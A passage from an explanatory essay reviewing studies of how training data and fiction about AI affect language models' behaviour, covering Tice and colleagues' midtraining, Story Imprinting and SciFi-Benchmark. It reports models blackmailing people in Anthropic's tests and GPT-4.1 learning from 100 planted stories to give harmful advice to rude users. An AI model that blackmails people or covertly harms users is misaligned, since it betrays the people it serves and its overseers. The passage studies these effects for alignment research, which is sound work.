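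Oddly, the model trained on the bad documents throughout behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model, misbehaving 21 per cent of the time against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train that behaviour out of a model later. Adding the same kind of document just before post-training left the model worse than the ordinary one. A developer who deleted every story about a murderous computer might therefore gain little, and could even make post-training harder.

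The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, so some of these differences may be chance. Their post-training was also simpler than a large company's, and its safety examples were mostly about people misusing a model rather than a model seeking power. More thorough post-training might have reduced the effect further or strengthened it.

A study of a different value, compassion for animals, found that the effect can wear off quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with this value. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The documents may have had a less lasting effect than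 those in Tice and colleagues' study because they resembled institutional reports and there were far fewer of them.

### Stories compared with other documents

Tice and colleagues also tried training on actual stories. One set consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character known only by a special symbol. Both sets improved the models' behaviour much less than the documents written to match the test.

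These results point in a different direction from Anthropic's, but they aren't a failed replication, since Anthropic's work came out later and used much larger models. Tice and colleagues point out that most of the words in a story go to scenery, plot and other characters. Their small models may also have been unable to generalize from a story about a pleasant journey down the Mississippi to a question about deceiving their developers. Anthropic's stories were about superintelligent AI following a detailed code of conduct, which is much closer to what its tests measured.

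If stories about well-behaved AI improve a model's behavior only on tests that resemble the stories, the same limit may apply to the harm done by stories about misbehaving AI. A novel about a robot army would then have little effect on an agent that handles a company's email.

What a model learns from a story could also depend on how closely a character resembles the assistant character the model plays. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. All the characters were human. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by slipping in harmful suggestions while staying friendly. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1 per cent.

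The researchers also gave different quirks to different kinds of character. When told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The trained model mostly learned to talk about bees, copying the characters who resembled the helpful assistant it already played. A model told to be unhelpful copied the dismissive characters instead.

If that pattern extends to machines in fiction, HAL and the humanoids should influence an assistant more than Skynet does, because they are polite, capable and devoted to their work until something goes wrong. In that case, the maintenance plot would be a worse influence than the robot revolt. The studies did not test this, and their training differed from ordinary pretraining because it mostly presented each story as the assistant's own reply to a request.

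Models also seem to play villains poorly. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) cites research in which models portrayed characters less faithfully the more wicked the characters were. This weakness might limit what an assistant learns from an openly evil machine, but it offers less protection against one like VIKI, which thinks it is doing the right thing.

### Asking a model to judge the machines

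A model can recall these stories without endorsing them. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to recall moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction, when a machine made an important decision. Without being given the books or scripts, the model wrote 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers, including what the machine did and some better and worse alternatives.

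People checked only a small part of this. Three raters marked the answers to 51 questions, drawn from six works that included *2001*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*, as desirable or undesirable. The main results use the 189 answers on which all the raters agreed:

| Whose judgement | Agreement with the raters |
| --- | --- |
| The fictional machines | 21.2% |
| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no written rules | 79.4% |
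| Gemini 1.5 Pro with its best constitution | 95.8% |

A constitution here is a list of rules included in the prompt. One constitution, a version of Asimov's Three Laws that a model had amended to remove ethical problems, scored 95.8 per cent. The original laws scored 91 per cent.

The comparison with fiction isn't quite fair to the fictional machines. The researchers scored HAL on what it did, but Gemini only on whether it could tell good answers from bad. Writers also choose moments when a machine's decision causes trouble, and the researchers made the test easier by leaving out answers on which the raters disagreed. The gain from the constitution is also uncertain, because the researchers asked Gemini whether an answer broke the rules when it had a constitution, but whether the answer was desirable when it didn't. Sermanet and colleagues admit that the second question is vaguer.

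They nevertheless conclude that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misread its orders the way fictional machines do. But, as in the reply to Loosemore, an AI can understand what people want and still act against it. The models in Anthropic's study recognised blackmail and committed it anyway.

The questions also show that the model sometimes misremembered the stories. It had WALL-E discover the plant in a boot, although in the film he finds it in a refrigerator and then puts it in the boot. More interestingly, its version of *The Terminator* had Skynet launch the missiles without malice, driven by "the imperative to preserve life on this planet". The model had replaced self-defence with the maintenance plot, giving Skynet a motive much like VIKI's.

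Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the error and say that most questions stay close to the originals. They reasonably argue that accuracy doesn't matter for testing a model's judgement. It matters more for finding out what models have learned from fiction, because a model may have absorbed a blend of many plots and summaries rather than the film people remember.

The researchers also had a model label the reasons for machines' bad decisions in about 13,000 moments from 783 works. Misinterpreted orders were the most common reason, at 14.8 per cent, followed by weighing some people's lives or interests against others' at 14.6 per cent and conflicting goals at 11.9 per cent. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and a lack of empathy for 0.5 per cent. Going by these figures, the maintenance plot is much more common in science fiction than people would expect from film posters. But the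 labels also depend on a model's memory, so it may have got other machines' motives wrong.
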